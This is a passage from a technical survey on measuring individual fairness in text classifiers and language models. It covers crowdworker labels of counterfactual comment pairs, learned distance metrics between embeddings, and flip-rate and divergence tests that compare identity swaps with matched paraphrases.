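| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 376 | 30 | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.01 | 342 | 49 | 78.3% | 66.7% |

The classifier is meant to find pairs that don't belong in the constraint set, which a rule that ignores the comments and labels every pair as alike can never do. Even so, the classifier with the lower threshold has slightly lower plain accuracy than that rule. This is because 394 of the 500 pairs are alike, so a small drop in accuracy on those outweighs a large gain on the other 106. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of pair equal weight. For the last row, it is the average of 86.8% and 46.6%.

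Even so, 66.7% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the lower threshold, the classifier would remove about 101 of the 500 pairs, 49 correctly and 52 wrongly. Among the 399 that remain, 57 (14%) would still not deserve equal treatment, compared with 21% before filtering. Dorner and colleagues saw no clear benefit from training a toxicity classifier on filtered pairs instead of the unfiltered pool.

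The classifier sensibly tended to reject pairs in which a program had replaced "boys" or "man" with the name of a group. In one example, a remark to "you boys" about going fishing on vacation becomes a remark to "you Hindus". Workers often rejected such pairs too, because addressing people by their religion can sound mocking. The classifier also rejected some of GPT-3's rewrites that had nothing to do with the original.

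### Language models as judges

A newer language model can classify pairs from written instructions, without being trained on thousands of labelled examples. Demir and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol this way to sort their pairs of requests, but reported no comparison with human labels.

Dorner and colleagues and Lerner and colleagues have published the workers' answers, which anyone can use to check a model judge. The result needs the same care as the BERT classifier's, because a model told to call unclear pairs alike could agree with the majority on nearly 80% of the 500 random pairs and still miss most of the pairs that matter. It would be most likely to miss asymmetric counterfactuals, since GPT-5.5 often failed to pick the more harmful of two phrases in tests of difference awareness. A fair test would report the two kinds of error separately. It would also include some new pairs, because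 a recent model may have been trained on the published answers.

When people are evenly split on a pair, agreement with the majority is also an odd target. It would be more useful to ask the model to estimate what share of people would object, then compare its estimate with the real share.

### What a majority vote leaves out

A majority vote gives the same result whether five or all nine of nine workers would protect a pair. This loss of detail matters because the dissenting answers were concentrated on particular pairs, not scattered over all of them as random slips would be. If every worker had had the same 83.2% chance of calling different treatment unfair for every GPT-3 pair, the majority would have failed to call it unfair for about two of the 240 pairs, but it failed to do so for 15.

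Lerner and colleagues studied the pairs that divided people most. From the earlier dataset they removed badly made pairs, took the 1,500 with the most varied answers, and asked 1,000 new people to judge 20 each, with at least ten people per pair. They measured variation with

u = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i. It is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, differ. If everyone agrees, u = 0. A split of eight to one gives 0.198, which was the median for pairs with nine answers in the earlier dataset, so a typical pair had a single dissenter. The median for the new judgements was 0.558, about what ten people produce when they split six, two and two. Pairs that swapped one category for another, such as Catholics for women, divided people more than swaps within gender, race or religion.

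Answers varied with education, politics and age. People whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of answering "Not Unfair" compared with people with a bachelor's degree. If 30% of the graduates gave that answer, about 25% of the high-school group would. Political independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, and people aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger people. The paper's text describes the age effect in the opposite direction, but its table implies that older people were more likely to want equal treatment. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity had no significant effect on people's own opinions.

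Race and LGBTQ+ identity did affect guesses about the average American's views, and age affected those guesses in the opposite direction from its effect on people's own views. This is a problem for the learned similarity function because Dorner and colleagues trained it on such guesses, which mix a person's sense of fairness with their beliefs about other people.

One remedy, which Dorner and colleagues mention, is to protect a pair if anyone on the panel thinks it deserves protection. This suits cases where wrongly treating two people differently is much worse than wrongly treating them alike. But the result depends on the size of the panel. Suppose 10% of people think that "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" deserve the same treatment. A panel of nine has a 61% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of 50 has a 99% chance. With a large enough panel, almost every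 pair gets protected, including the asymmetric ones that the study was meant to remove.

Another option is to predict each person's answers separately and then combine them. The designer can choose how much each person's views count, for example by giving more weight to the group a comment mentions. In a related experiment, Lerner and colleagues trained one classifier per demographic group and let the classifiers vote, so that each group counted equally regardless of how many members took part. Voting did significantly better than a single classifier trained on all the answers for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none.

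However, the gains may not come from equal representation. Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy whatever data they were trained on, and here the combined classifiers were compared with a single one. Well-represented groups gained too, with balanced accuracy rising from 63.0% to 68.4% for white people. A classifier trained on one group's answers was not usually the best at predicting that group's answers. The one trained on non-white people's answers predicted those answers with 55.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the one trained on white people's answers.

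### Whether crowdworkers should decide

Dorner and colleagues advise against using their labels directly to judge fairness in high-stakes applications. Their workers all lived in the United States. They weren't experts in hate speech or discrimination law, and the filter didn't directly affect them. A panel can also include no one from a small group. If 1% of workers are Muslim, a random panel of nine has about a 9% chance of including at least one. Lerner and colleagues recorded six characteristics of the people they asked, but not religion, so their data can't show whether Muslims judge pairs about Muslims differently.

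Jung and colleagues argue that stakeholders (the people a decision affects) and experts who know the context should define fairness. Their framework allows for disagreement by giving each ordered pair a weight w, the share of stakeholders who want the constraint on that pair. The training algorithm multiplies w by how far the classifier's violation of the constraint exceeds the slack γ, and keeps the average of these products below a limit η. Exceeding the slack by 0.3 counts as 0.27 if 90% of stakeholders want the constraint and 0.03 if only 10% do. A minority's view therefore has only a small effect, even if that minority is the group at risk.

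Their own study surveyed 43 undergraduates rather than the people affected. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from COMPAS and was asked only whether the two should get the same prediction, without the option of one-way answers. The students marked 1,432 pairs for equal treatment, about two thirds of those shown. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy far more than others', even among students who had marked similar numbers of pairs, though part of that variation may come from which pairs each student saw.

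In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues interviewed eight social-work students and four parents about software that helps hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In interviews of about 90 minutes each, the participants compared 14 pairs of invented cases and said whether the software should give both cases the same risk label or put one first.

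All 12 participants agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was clearly more serious. Most wanted equal treatment when the cases differed only in the family's race or the child's gender. When only the child's age differed, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal treatment. One participant reasoned that a twelve-year-old can explain what is happening more easily than a four-year-old, while another felt that age alone shouldn't matter. Dorner and colleagues expect stakeholders and experts to disagree less than crowdworkers do. These interviews give little support for this, although 12 people are a small sample and child-welfare cases give people more to disagree about than two versions of one comment do.

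Interviews reveal misunderstandings that a multiple-choice form would record as ordinary answers. One participant called a low-risk prediction unfair because she thought it was wrong, without comparing it to any other case. Workers who judged pairs of comments may have done the same. Other interviewees found it hard to weigh several differences at once, even though Cheng and colleagues had already left out most of the 100 or more attributes that the real software uses. Pairs that differ in one respect are easier to judge, but a real filter must handle comments that differ in many.

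Cheng and colleagues suggest resolving disagreements by a voting rule or by having stakeholders deliberate. Deliberation, unlike voting, can change people's minds. For example, the participant who discounted age might accept the point about a four-year-old's speech. But deliberation is also slow. The 12 interviews produced 20.5 hours of recordings, and the fixed comparisons covered 14 pairs. A developer could reasonably use both methods, asking crowdworkers to vote on many pairs and then having the people the filter affects discuss the pairs that divided the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers can also mostly agree on a pair because few of them belong to the group that would object, so the people affected should discuss some of the uncontested pairs too.

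### Judgements as a graph

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* describes a way to get many pairs from fewer judgements. It represents the judgements as a fairness graph, in which each point is an individual and a line joins two individuals who deserve the same treatment. For comments, each line would be a pair with φ = 0, so the graph holds the same information as a constraint set.

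People can build the graph by judging pairs directly or by sorting individuals into classes, where every two members of a class are linked. If people rate 100 comments from one to five stars and 20 comments land at each level, 100 ratings produce 950 pairs. Sorting also keeps the judgments consistent, because anyone who puts A with B and B with C has put A with C. However, one wrong rating links a comment to about 20 others it shouldn't match.

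The researchers built one such graph for about 1,500 American communities by averaging residents' star ratings for safety. Each rating was an opinion about a single community, not a judgement about which communities deserve equal treatment. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may be biased in favour of African-American neighbourhoods, since residents tend to think well of their own area.

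When people can't compare members of different groups without prejudice, the researchers propose ranking each group separately and pairing individuals who hold similar positions, such as those in the top tenth of each ranking. They did this with COMPAS, using a company's risk scores in place of human rankings. For comments, raters could rank remarks about Muslims and remarks about Christians separately, and a program could then pair remarks from the most offensive tenth of each. But the method assumes that remarks with equal rank deserve equal treatment. If people write far worse things about Muslims than about Christians, it could pair threats against Muslims with mild rudeness about Christians.

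A graph can be useful without covering everyone. The researchers trained a model on the community data and measured its consistency, which is 100% when all linked communities get the same prediction. Consistency was 59% with ratings for 10% of the training communities, compared with 68% for the full graph. Ratings for 30% to 40% of the communities came close to the full graph's result. Getting by with fewer ratings depends on the judges largely agreeing. The researchers assume theirs do, and they expect the method to lose its advantage where judges don't.

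## Learning a distance between texts

Unlike a constraint set, a distance applies to texts that nobody has paired and allows degrees of similarity. The classifier that Dorner and colleagues trained on crowdworkers' answers also applies to new pairs, but its outputs need not satisfy the triangle inequality.

People find it hard to put numbers on similarity, so researchers choose a family of formulas and pick one from it using judgements people find easier.

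### Distances between embeddings

The usual starting point is an embedding, a list of numbers e(x) that a language model computes from a text x. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Yurochkin and Sun represented each comment as a list of 768 numbers by averaging the lists that BERT produces for the pieces of the comment.

Write z = e(x) − e(x') for the difference between two embeddings. The ordinary straight-line distance is √(zᵀz), which gives every direction the same weight. The Mahalanobis distance puts a matrix of weights Σ in the middle:

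d(x, x') = √(zᵀΣz).

If an embedding had only two numbers and Σ were diagonal with entries a and b, the distance would be √(az₁² + bz₂²). Setting b = 0 would remove the second number from the distance. The off-diagonal entries of Σ make it possible to remove directions that combine several numbers too, which matters because no single number in a BERT embedding represents religion or gender. Σ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀΣz is never negative.

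In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) proposed two methods for finding Σ. They chose this family of distances because complicated differences between texts tend to become roughly linear in an embedding. Their definition omits the square root, which doesn't change which texts are closest but breaks the triangle inequality. If three texts lie on a straight line, each 1 from the next, the squared distance between the ends is 4, which is more than 1 + 1.

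Embedding distances also have no natural unit. Two comments might be 0.3 apart under one model and 30 apart under another, while the total variation distance between outputs never exceeds 1. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore require D(Mx, My) ≤ L·d(x, y), where L is a constant that someone has to choose. If L is large enough, almost any classifier satisfies the condition.

### Removing the directions in which variants differ

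Mukherjee and colleagues call their first method FACE, short for factor analysis of comparable embeddings. It assumes that every embedding has the form

e(x) = Au + Bv + noise,

where u holds the sensitive attributes of the text, such as the group it names, and v holds the attributes that matter for the task. The matrices A and B turn these attributes into directions in the embedding. Nobody observes u or v, but a group of comparable texts should share v and differ mainly in u. The method uses such groups to estimate the directions in A:

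1. Collect groups of comparable texts, such as a comment and its word-replacement variants.
2. Subtract each group's average embedding from its members. This removes whatever the members have in common.
3. Put the remainders from all groups together and find the k directions along which they vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
4. Make these directions the columns of a matrix Q, and set Σ = I − QQᵀ.

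The identity matrix I would give the ordinary distance. Subtracting QQᵀ gives the k directions no weight and leaves the rest unchanged.

Yurochkin and Sun applied this to toxic comments. They made variants with 25 identity words and removed the top 25 of 768 directions. For biographies they swapped male and female pronouns, so each group had two members, and again removed 25 directions. The method doesn't determine k, the number of directions to remove. Removing too few leaves some of the variation in identity in the distance, and removing too many discards information needed for the task.

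Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first measuring toxicity and the second which group the text names. Three variants of a bland remark have embeddings (0.2, 0.9), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1). Subtracting their average, (0.2, 0.5), gives (0, 0.4), (0, 0) and (0, −0.4). All the variation lies along (0, 1), and removing that direction leaves a distance that depends only on toxicity.

If the group instead consists of "That's so gay" at (0.8, 0.9) and "That's so straight" at (0.2, 0.1), the two differ by (0.6, 0.8), and the method removes that direction.

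| Difference between two texts | Distance after removing (0, 1) | Distance after removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), identity only | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0), toxicity only | 1 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8), both | 0.6 | 0 |

The second distance fails in three ways. It understates a difference in toxicity, lets a classifier treat two texts differently because of identity alone, and requires equal scores for an insult and a harmless remark.

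Systematic differences in toxicity distort the estimate, for example when a word list's terms for one group are more often used as insults. One asymmetric pair among thousands would hardly affect it, and neither would many pairs whose toxicity differences cancelled out. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't correct a systematic difference. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on the error in Σ that has two parts, and only one of them shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The other is 1/(R − 1), where R is the ratio of the variation along the weakest sensitive direction to the largest variation from everything else. If R is 11, this part is 0.1. If R is 2, it is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

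The method applies the same Σ to every text, even if Σ is estimated perfectly. A distance that ignores the difference between "gay" and "straight" in "Some people are gay" may also ignore it in "That's so gay". BERT's embedding of a word depends on its context, so the insulting use may lie along a separate direction that isn't removed, but the method doesn't ensure this.

### Fitting a distance to labelled pairs

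The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" depends on the distance:

P(comparable) = 2σ(−d²) = 2/(1 + e^(d²)).

At distance 0 the probability is 1. It falls to one half when d² is about 1.1, and to about 0.09 when d² is 3. The method adjusts Σ in small steps to find the value that makes the recorded labels most probable. After each step it replaces Σ with the nearest positive semidefinite matrix, so that no squared distance becomes negative. The quantity it maximises is concave in Σ, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

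Fitting a distance this way converts disagreement among people into a degree of difference between texts. Suppose people judge many pairs that differ by 1 in toxicity and in nothing else. If 10% of the answers are "comparable", the best-fitting distance is about 1.7, and if 70% are, it is about 0.8. But a distance of 0.8 could mean either that everyone sees a slight difference or that 30% of people see a serious one.

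EXPLORE also needs examples of texts that are not comparable, and whoever picks them makes a moral choice. In a test on census records, Mukherjee and colleagues labelled a man and a woman comparable if both earned more than $50,000 a year or both earned less, and labelled people from different income groups not comparable. A woman underpaid at less than $50,000 would therefore count as unlike an equally qualified man who earns more than that. They later removed a direction that predicts gender, but the labels still define similarity by existing incomes.

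Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply large groups of examples that clearly belong together, because it makes fuller use of such groups. They recommend EXPLORE when people disagree about what belongs together, because it can handle groups and pairs whose members differ in relevant ways. For comments, this suggests using FACE on variants of bland remarks and EXPLORE on crowdworkers' judgments of pairs whose similarity is unclear.

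### What the fitted distance inherits from its pairs

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on embeddings of single words. For FACE, they used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group, reasoning that a task such as screening résumés should treat all names alike. For EXPLORE, they used 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs made up of a positive and a negative word as not comparable.

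They then ran ten word embedding association tests. Each test checks whether one set of words, such as European American names, is closer to pleasant words relative to unpleasant ones than another set is, such as African American names. Three tests covered associations worth keeping, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The other seven covered racial, gender or age stereotypes, and all were statistically significant under the ordinary distance.

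Both EXPLORE and FACE with 50 directions kept the three useful associations and made five of the seven stereotypes non-significant, but a non-significant stereotype can still be present. Under EXPLORE, for example, the association of science with male terms and the arts with female terms fell from an effect size of 1.05 to 0.65, just short of significance.

Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms. The association's effect size was 1.5 at first, 1.34 under EXPLORE and 1.16 under FACE. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding comparable gender terms to the training data, which contained only names. Removing more directions instead can strengthen an association. The effect size for the age stereotype was 1.0 under the ordinary distance, 0.5 after FACE removed three directions and 1.16 after it removed 50.

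A learned distance covers every text, but it discounts only the kinds of difference found in its training pairs. If no pair mentions autism, the distance between "I'm an autistic dad" and "I'm a dad" may stay large, and a chatbot could respond very differently to the two without breaking the rule. A constraint set has the same gap, but the missing pair is easier to notice there than in a 768 by 768 matrix of weights that returns a number for every pair.

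People can check such a distance by judging pairs that it puts close together. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) sets out such a study for software that predicts reoffending. Crowdworkers see two defendants whom a similarity function rates as highly similar but whose risk scores differ widely, and say whether the outcome is fair. If they often call it fair, the function leaves out something relevant. The same check would work for comments, but it can't detect pairs that a distance wrongly puts far apart, because individual fairness doesn't constrain those pairs.

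### Asking an arbiter

Instead of starting from an embedding, Ilvento starts from a person, a "human fairness arbiter" who knows the task, has no explicit biases and can recognise similarity without being able to write down a formula. The arbiter answers three types of question:

- A real-valued query asks how far x is from y.
- A triplet query asks whether a is closer to b or to c.
- A quad query asks whether a and b are further apart than x and y.

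Real-valued queries are the hardest to answer consistently, so Ilvento's method replaces most of them with triplet queries. A classifier that is fair under distances smaller than the true ones is also fair under the true ones, so the method doesn't need to learn the full metric, only distances that are not too large. Ilvento uses the term α-submetric for a distance that never exceeds the true one by more than α.

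The construction uses one text r as a representative. By the triangle inequality, |d(r, x) − d(r, y)| is never more than d(x, y), so the distances from r alone give a submetric for all pairs. To find these distances, the method sorts the other texts by their distance from r, using a triplet query for each comparison. It then queries the actual distances from r to the nearest and farthest texts. If these differ by more than α, it splits the list in half and repeats this check on each half. Otherwise it gives every text in that part of the list the same distance.

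A standard method can sort 1,000 comments using fewer than 9,000 triplet answers, whereas measuring every pair directly would require 499,500 distances. Ilvento finds that the number of real-valued queries grows in proportion to the larger of 1/α and log N, where N is the number of texts.

A submetric based on a single representative r loses detail. If r is a bland remark, a threat against Muslims and a harmless but unusual comment might both be at distance 0.5 from it. The submetric then puts them at distance 0 from each other, although they could be as much as 1 apart, and a filter that obeys it must give them the same score. Giving them the same score can't violate the true metric, but it makes the filter less accurate. Taking the largest distance for each pair across several representatives reduces the problem.

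If at least 4% of all comments are close to each comment of interest, Ilvento's formula requires about 156 random representatives for a 95% chance of covering the comments of interest. Sorting 1,000 comments by their distance from each representative would take up to 1.4 million triplet answers in total. Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and suggests that a cleverer choice of representatives would reduce the number needed.

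Ilvento's main results also assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, whose answers never change or conflict. In the interviews about child-welfare software, all 12 people agreed on only one of 14 pairs, which makes this assumption hard to accept. A relaxed version lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and give slightly inaccurate numbers, but it still doesn't allow for people who disagree about what matters.

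The method also depends on the triangle inequality, which a rater's judgments of the film complaints can violate. If "so old" is the representative, a rater might put "so lame" at distance 0 from it, "so gay" at distance 1 from it, and "so lame" and "so gay" at distance 0 from each other. The construction would then give the last pair a distance of 1 and permit the difference in treatment that the rater ruled out.

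To cover new texts, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn to predict whether a text lies within a given distance of each representative. This is a substantial assumption for comments, and the paper reports no experiments that test it.

### What a small sample can guarantee

Kim and colleagues consider a metric that may have no simple form at all. A panel supplies distances for a random sample of pairs, possibly with errors that average out. Such a sample can't guarantee fairness for every pair, since it reveals nothing about an arbitrary pair outside it. Kim and colleagues therefore ask for fairness on average over many large sets of pairs, a standard they call metric multifairness. For every set S in a collection C, it requires

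average of |f(x) − f(x')| over S ≤ average of d(x, x') over S + τ,

where f(x) is a prediction between −1 and 1 and τ is a tolerance.

How much this protects people depends on the choice of sets. Suppose S contains every pair of one comment about Muslims and one about Christians. Many of these pairs match an insult with a bland remark, so the average distance is large. A filter could then score bland remarks about Muslims much higher than bland remarks about Christians without the average difference in scores exceeding that distance. If S contained only pairs of bland remarks, the average distance would be small, and the difference in scores would exceed it. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a rich collection of overlapping sets, such as all sets that a short decision tree can pick out.

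When a set's average distance is small, the average guarantee also limits the difference in predictions for most individual pairs. If the average distance and τ are both 0.01, the predictions differ by at most 0.02 on average, so at most a fifth of the pairs can have predictions that differ by more than 0.1.

The number of sampled distances needed grows with log|C|/(γτ²), where |C| is the number of sets and γ is the share of all pairs in the smallest set. Going from a thousand sets to a million about doubles the sample, while halving the tolerance τ quadruples it. If a group rarely appears in comments, γ is small and the sample must be much larger, unless the panel deliberately judges more pairs about that group. Kim and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that guarantees multifairness from substantially fewer random samples must sometimes make predictions hardly more accurate than if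 it had seen no distances.

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the distance has the Mahalanobis form, which lets them compute it for every pair. Kim and colleagues don't make that assumption, but their guarantee holds only for averages. This weaker guarantee may be more trustworthy for text, because there is little reason to expect a linear transformation of an embedding to capture moral similarity.

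### Learning from noisy comparisons

Olson and colleagues combine Ilvento's triplet questions with the Mahalanobis distance, and allow people to make mistakes. Asked whether i is closer to j or to k, an expert answers j with probability

P(j) = 1/(1 + e^(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians commonly use for comparisons between two options. If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the expert picks the closer option 88% of the time. If they are 1 and 1.1, the expert picks it only 52% of the time. Errors therefore become rarer as the gap between the squared distances grows.

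Olson and colleagues write the weight matrix as K = AAᵀ, where A has few columns, which means that only a few directions matter. They want the A that makes the recorded answers most probable. Gradient descent, which improves A in small steps, has no guarantee of converging quickly from an arbitrary starting point, because the function it minimises is not convex. But the function is well behaved close to the right answer, so the algorithm first finds a good place to start:

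1. For each individual i, it sets up a random walk over the other individuals that tends to move towards those whom experts judged further from i. The long-run share of time the walk spends at j reveals the squared distance between i and j, up to a constant.
2. It removes the constants and solves an eigenvector problem to obtain a rough estimate, A₀.
3. It runs gradient descent from A₀.

After T steps with n individuals, the error in K is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. The first term soon becomes negligible. Doubling the number of individuals halves the second term but requires about eight times as many answers, because the theorem assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets.

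Olson and colleagues simulated people's answers in their experiments rather than collecting them. They generated a random metric for each dataset, treated it as the truth and produced the answers with their own model. The data were either synthetic or tables about matters such as employment, credit card default and diabetes, not text. For the synthetic data, they used 120 individuals with 20 features each and included half of all possible triplets. That makes about 840,000 answers, which would take people about 2,300 hours at ten seconds each. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a Mahalanobis distance when one exists and people err as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people's views of fairness have that form.

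Olson and colleagues next trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance and tested them under the true one. For their main measure, they searched for a record close to the original on which the classifier does worse, then divided the error there by the original error. An average ratio near 1 suggests fair treatment. In the five settings they highlight, the ratios under the two distances differed by 0.14% to 0.60%. In another dataset, on crime in American communities, the ratio was 1.11 under the estimated distance and 1.18 under the true one, a gap of 6.2%.

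The results are less reassuring for the worst-treated pair, which the original definition of individual fairness protects. In one synthetic setting, the largest difference in output per unit of distance was 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one. For credit card default, the estimate was too high, at 2.5 instead of 0.9. Olson and colleagues point out that this measure is unstable, because a tiny error in a very small distance can change the ratio greatly. That is a fair reason to compare algorithms by an average instead, but a good average can still hide very unequal treatment of one pair.

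Applying the method to comments would also require far fewer features than the 768 in a BERT embedding. Olson and colleagues treat the number of features p as fixed, and say that their gradient descent results extend to a growing p only if p⁴ becomes small relative to n. With 768 features, p⁴ is about 350 billion. Compressing the embeddings to 20 numbers, as they did with their tables, would help, but it could discard the difference between a remark and an insult before any expert had answered a question.

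### Ordinary embedding distance as a shortcut

The easiest option is to skip the learning and use an embedding's own distance. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) embedded 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a US medical exam dataset and paired each with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so this amounts to using a Mahalanobis distance with Σ = I.

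A language model, Qwen3-14B, then answered both questions in a pair together. Its instructions were to identify the decisive clinical features, give similar inputs similar scores, and ignore age, gender and race unless they were clinically relevant. When a question appeared in two pairs and got different answers, a further prompt had the model review them. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 68% when the model answered one question at a time.

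This is a large gain in accuracy, but Wang, Shen and colleagues report no measure of fairness. They didn't, for example, change patients' race and count how often the answers changed. They also introduced the pairing, the detailed instructions and the review step together, so the gain can't be credited to treating similar cases alike. Seeing a near-duplicate question may just give the model more information.

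Their examples show where embedding distance works and where it fails. In one pair, which has a cosine similarity of 0.96, two women aged 43 and 48 develop the same liver damage after surgery under a general anaesthetic. The correct diagnosis is the same, and the ages are irrelevant. In another pair, which has a similarity of 0.90, both questions quote the same abstract about an asthma drug, but one asks why a measurement has a larger standard error and the other asks which statistical test to use. The embeddings are close because the questions share a long passage, even though the correct answers are unrelated.

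An embedding reflects a text's topic, vocabulary and style, while a task usually depends on much less. "Muslims are dangerous" and "Muslims are not dangerous" share a topic and nearly all their words, but a toxicity filter should treat them differently. Polite remarks about immigration and football share neither, but the filter should pass both. The ordinary distance between embeddings also gives full weight to the group a text names, an influence FACE was designed to remove. In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, European American names were closer than African American names to pleasant words under the ordinary distance, with effect sizes of 1.3 to 1.5. A developer who used this distance to define fairness would build those stereotypes into the definition.

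Wang, Shen and colleagues list learning task-specific metrics with clinical supervision as future work, and note that their results are not always stable. Until such a metric exists, embedding distance is better suited to picking out candidate pairs, perhaps a few thousand from millions, so that people can decide which of them should be treated alike.

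## Measuring whether paired inputs are treated alike

Once people have decided which pairs a model should treat alike, a tester can run both inputs in each pair through the model and compare the outputs. A classifier outputs labels or scores, which the tester can compare with simple arithmetic, but the same classifier can look almost perfectly fair on one measure and poor on another.

### Labels, scores and probabilities

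The simplest measure is pair agreement, the share of pairs for which the classifier gives both members the same label. The flip rate is one minus pair agreement. If a filter keeps one comment and removes the other in 30 of 1,000 pairs, pair agreement is 97% and the flip rate is 3%.

Prediction consistency is stricter because it counts an input as consistent only if all its variants get the same label as the original. With Garg and colleagues' list of 50 identity words, a comment that contains one of them has 49 variants. If each variant independently flips the label 1% of the time, pair agreement is 99%, but prediction consistency is 0.99^49, or about 61%. For comments with two listed words and 97 variants, consistency would be about 38%, so the figure means little without the number of variants.

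In practice, flips are rarely independent. With 49 variants per comment, a flip rate of 1% could mean that 1% of comments flip under every swap, which gives a consistency of 99%, or that 49% of comments each flip under a single swap, which gives 51%. Reporting both flip rate and consistency shows whether the flips are concentrated in a few comments or spread over many.

The counterfactual token fairness gap (CTF gap) of Garg and colleagues uses scores instead of labels. A tester averages |f(x) − f(x')| over the word-replacement variants x' of each text x, then averages the results over all texts. For "Some people are gay" and its four variants in the opening example, the average difference is 0.78. Because the CTF gap is an average, a value of 0.05 may mean that every pair differs by 0.05, or that 5% of pairs differ by 1 and the rest not at all.

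Multiple-choice questions need a measure that handles more than two answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the full sets of probabilities P and Q that a model gives to the possible answers. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)),

where the sums run over the answers k. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Here is how the measures treat three changes in the probability of "yes":

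| Change | Label at a threshold of 0.5 | Difference in score | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | Stays the same | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Flips | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Flips | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

As Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?*, the first change doesn't affect the flip rate, even though it triples the probability of "no" from 5% to 15%. The last change is trivial, but the flip rate counts it in full. JSD gives the first change about three times the weight of the second because it is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. Its main drawback is that it requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release.

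None of these measures records the direction of a change. A classifier that gives every input the same answer scores perfectly on all of them, and a model that almost always gives the same answer comes close. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a model answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, so a small edit could hardly change the label. In simulations based on the models' real answers, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed.

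### Comparing an identity edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's gender matters clinically. When they swapped every gendered term, an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. They also tried leaving gender alone and having another model reword one sentence, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference is about seven questions, well within what chance could produce, so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

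A version with 70 billion parameters changed fewer answers, 7.4% after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The difference between these two rates is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038), so the larger model did seem to respond slightly to gender itself.

No edit can change gender alone, because gender has to be expressed in words. A tester might swap pronouns, replace "male" with "female", or change the patient's name. Each option also changes how common the words are and how they fit the rest of the sentence, and a language model may respond to any of these changes. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment. Asking for "the effect of gender" assumes that every way of expressing it would have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. This problem would remain even if sex could be separated from what society attaches to it,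 which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubted.

A paraphrase estimates how much of the change comes from wording. To be a fair comparison, it should alter about as much text as the identity edit. Yang and colleagues measured text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, and proceeded as follows:

1. Calculate the share of tokens that the identity edit changed.
2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original while changing the same share, and tell it after each attempt how far off it was.
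3. Accept a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target. If 50 attempts fail, use the closest one that changes less than the target.

In one 58-token example, a patient asks about arms that ache after a sneeze. The gender swap changes one token, and so does the matched paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". Matching the number of changed tokens matters because larger rewordings cause more flips, so a one-word gender swap would look harmless next to a paraphrase of the whole text. When the researchers increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

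The statistical test then works on each prompt separately. For prompt i, it takes

Δᵢ = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased).

If the swap moves the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 and the paraphrase moves it from 0.95 to 0.90, the two divergences are about 0.021 and 0.007, and Δᵢ is 0.014. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average of these differences is above zero by more than chance would explain. The test is paired because a model is unsure about some questions and shifts its answers to them after any edit. Subtracting the two divergences for the same question removes much of that variation. Flip rates give only one number per dataset, so the team resampled the questions many times, keeping each question's swap and paraphrase together, and counted how often the swap did not cause more flips than the paraphrase.

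### Earlier findings against the new baseline

MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset paper, reported that changes in gender and style influence language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched paraphrases. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Combining the questions and edits with two Llama 3.1 models and five measures gave 120 tests.

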